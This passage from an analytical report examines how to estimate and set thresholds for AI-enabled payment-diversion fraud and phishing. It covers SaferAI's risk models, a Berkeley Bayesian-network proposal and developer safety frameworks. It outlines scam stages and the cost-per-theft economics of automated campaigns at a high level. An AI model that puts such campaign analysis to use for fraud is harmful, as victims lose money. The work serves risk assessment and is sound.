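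An evaluator of payment diversion could avoid some of this by using measured rates where they exist, such as the result of a confirmation trial, and asking experts only about the rest. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled uplift studies would be the ideal source, but point out that they are expensive and can test only existing models, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a score that no model has reached. Those estimates are useful only if the score is relevant, which is doubtful for persuasion.

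SaferAI's "state of the art" setting was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and a version of OpenAI's o3, which scored 12.5% on BountyBench. Given how well newer models can hack, SaferAI's other setting, in which AI solves every task in both benchmarks, is probably closer to current capabilities. Its estimates of total harm are considerably higher still.

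### Berkeley's network for phishing

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more general use of Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses AI-enabled phishing to illustrate how an evaluator could build one. The outlined network has nodes for the credibility of the message, AI's command of language, the type of attacker, the rate at which defences detect attacks, and how quickly defenders adapt.

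SaferAI's network is essentially a chain of steps that must all succeed. It efficiently calculates the chance of a successful attack, but Murray and colleagues say it can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. An analyst with a fuller network could answer such questions, for example by working backwards from a series of thefts to see whether better messages or weaker defences were the more likely cause. Jackson and colleagues also suggest changing one node at a time to find out which improvement in AI, or which defence, would make the most difference.

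Berkeley's outline also has the advantage of including defenders. SaferAI's models hold defences constant as AI improves, which *Quantitative AI risk assessment* lists as an open problem. However, the five nodes in Berkeley's outline cover the message and the reaction to it, but not the conversation or the payment, so the network would need most of the payment-diversion tree attached to it to model business email compromise.

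A fuller network also needs many more numbers. A node with four possible states that depends on three others with three states each has 27 combinations of causes. Each combination requires three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to one), so this one node needs 81. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data may be too scarce to fill a complex network and expect the first networks to be small. They suggest combining test results, threat reports and expert opinion, but warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats that help to sell products.

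For payment diversion, a sensible compromise would be to keep the chain and add nodes only for shared causes that would noticeably change the estimate. Two such causes are the strictness of the firm and the quality of the research file, which affects both the first message and the later conversation.

### The objection of false precision

A figure such as 5.5% looks measured even when every number behind it is a guess. Jackson and colleagues reply that a network can avoid the overconfidence of a single number by giving each quantity a probability distribution. That helps only if the distributions reflect the actual uncertainty. SaferAI's simulated experts were less uncertain than the human experts, possibly because the invented personalities were too similar, and a simulation using their narrow ranges would make the final estimate look precise.

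Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers also lets experts see exactly where they disagree. "AI makes invoice fraud more dangerous" is hard to dispute usefully, but if one expert puts confirmation with AI at 0.45 and another at 0.32, they can run a trial to find out who is closer. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* compares the field today to nuclear safety in 1975, when American regulators published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the numbers, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with such minor events.

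A commenter on the SaferAI summary doubted that the comparison holds and argued for asking experts directly for the total yearly harm. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Multiplying the narrow answers hides that disagreement in a structure the organisers chose. SaferAI answered that narrow questions are easier to reason about, and that experts asked for a total may each be imagining a different attack. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that these may not apply to its own models. It hopes to use both methods and compare the results.

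The commenter's argument about structure is stronger. In the payment-diversion example, recognising that some firms are lax at both steps raises the baseline from 1.7% to 2.7%, and a shortage of bank accounts reduces the growth in thefts from sixteenfold to sevenfold. Experts could agree on every number in the tree without noticing either problem. Publishing the numbers still helps outsiders find such mistakes, but the evaluator should also publish results for other plausible structures.

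The commenter's other main point was that attackers and defenders react. High profits attract more attacks, while heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. Suppose each AI-assisted group makes 50 attempts a year, and the resulting losses persuade every company to adopt the call back that holds confirmation at 0.03. Each group can then expect 0.18 thefts a year, almost the same as the 0.17 before AI. A static model would predict a sixteenfold increase, but the lasting effect would be the cost of the phone calls and the thefts that happened before companies started making them. SaferAI agrees that the biggest drawback of its models at present is probably that they are static.

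Only comparison with real events can show whether such estimates are accurate. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with incident data, and Jackson and colleagues leave validating their proposed networks to future research. One test for fraud would be to build a model from information available before a chosen date and see whether it predicts the following year's change in reported losses. The result would be weak evidence, since changes in reporting habits and bank controls also affect reported losses.

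### Thresholds for fraud

A risk estimate is most useful if someone has already decided how to respond to a high one. Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities or risks that would lead them to add protections or hold back a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Those threats are mostly forms of hacking.

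Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in frameworks published in 2024 and 2025. The thresholds from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft covered capabilities such as discovering unknown software flaws or automating attacks on well-defended networks. Only Meta's covered fraud. It described widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through scams carried out at scale over long conversations. A model would make this possible if it could automate a scam from start to finish, including winning the victim's trust, coordinating several platforms and moving the money, for significantly less than criminals charge for such services.

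Frameworks change, so an evaluator should check the current version before relying on any threshold. For example, Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) that it had replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The criterion changed from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, in version 1.1 of the old framework, to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one.

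The change of wording makes a large difference for a crime like fraud. People already carry out every step of a scam without AI, so it is hard to argue that a model uniquely enables one, except perhaps by making it cheaper. But a model that triples a scam's chance of success might well contribute substantially.

#### What estimate would show that a threshold was crossed

A threshold like the one for fraud in Meta's earlier framework calls for two estimates. The first is the probability that a model completes the whole campaign by itself, and the second is the probability that it completes every stage before the payment. An evaluator should report the second separately because a laboratory can't test the payment, and a model that has to move the money unaided may never meet the threshold while people still supply the bank accounts.

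The second estimate is the cost per successful theft, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. Suppose criminals charge $2,000 for each successful theft, and an automated attempt costs $5. The automated campaign is cheaper at a 1% success rate, when each theft costs $500, but not at 0.2%, when each costs $2,500. The prices are invented, but the calculation shows that an automated campaign can be cheaper even if the model fails far more often than a skilled person.

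Jackson and colleagues find that many frameworks use words such as "substantially" and "significantly", which leave the developer to decide what counts. A few have used numbers instead. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks, though OpenAI later dropped this. The AI developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. In the earlier example, AI reduced a fraud group's work from 5,600 hours to 1,037 for the same number of thefts, making the group about 5.4 times as productive. That would pass a twofold threshold for fraud but not a tenfold one.

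A numerical threshold also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a successful fraud by 30% over the previous model. None would cross a threshold set at a twofold increase, but after five models the chance would be 3.7 times its starting value. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with existing AI systems can gradually make a dangerous level of risk seem normal. For a threshold on total harm, the baseline should therefore be fraud without AI, or fraud with the AI available at a stated date.

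A developer could instead base the threshold on losses to society. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* offers a baseline and raises the question of whether a 10% increase in cybercrime should be enough to trigger action. For business email compromise, the developer would have to rely on an estimate made before release rather than wait for official statistics, which can't isolate AI's contribution.

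That estimate depends heavily on how many criminals adopt the model. If each group that adopts it steals 3.3 times as much as before, and the other groups carry on as usual, total losses rise by 10% when 4.4% of groups have adopted it. If those groups also make five times as many attempts, adoption by 0.65% of groups is enough. Total losses could therefore cross a threshold while almost all fraudsters still work without the model. An error in the estimated number of attempts could also matter more than an error in any stage test.

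The developer also has to decide how sure it must be that a model crosses the risk threshold before it acts. Suppose its best estimate is that the model multiplies the chance of success by 3.3, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 1.5 and 7.3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above two is 85%, above three 58%, and above five 19%. With a threshold of three, the developer would act if it went by its best estimate, but not if it required 90% confidence.

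Requiring 90% confidence would put most of the risk of a mistake on potential victims, who have no say in the release. Jackson and colleagues describe the level at which risk becomes intolerable as a question for society that statistics cannot settle. A framework could at least state the answer in a form that outsiders can check. For example, it could commit the developer to add safeguards whenever there is more than a one-in-four chance that a model would triple the success rate of payment diversion against companies with ordinary defences.
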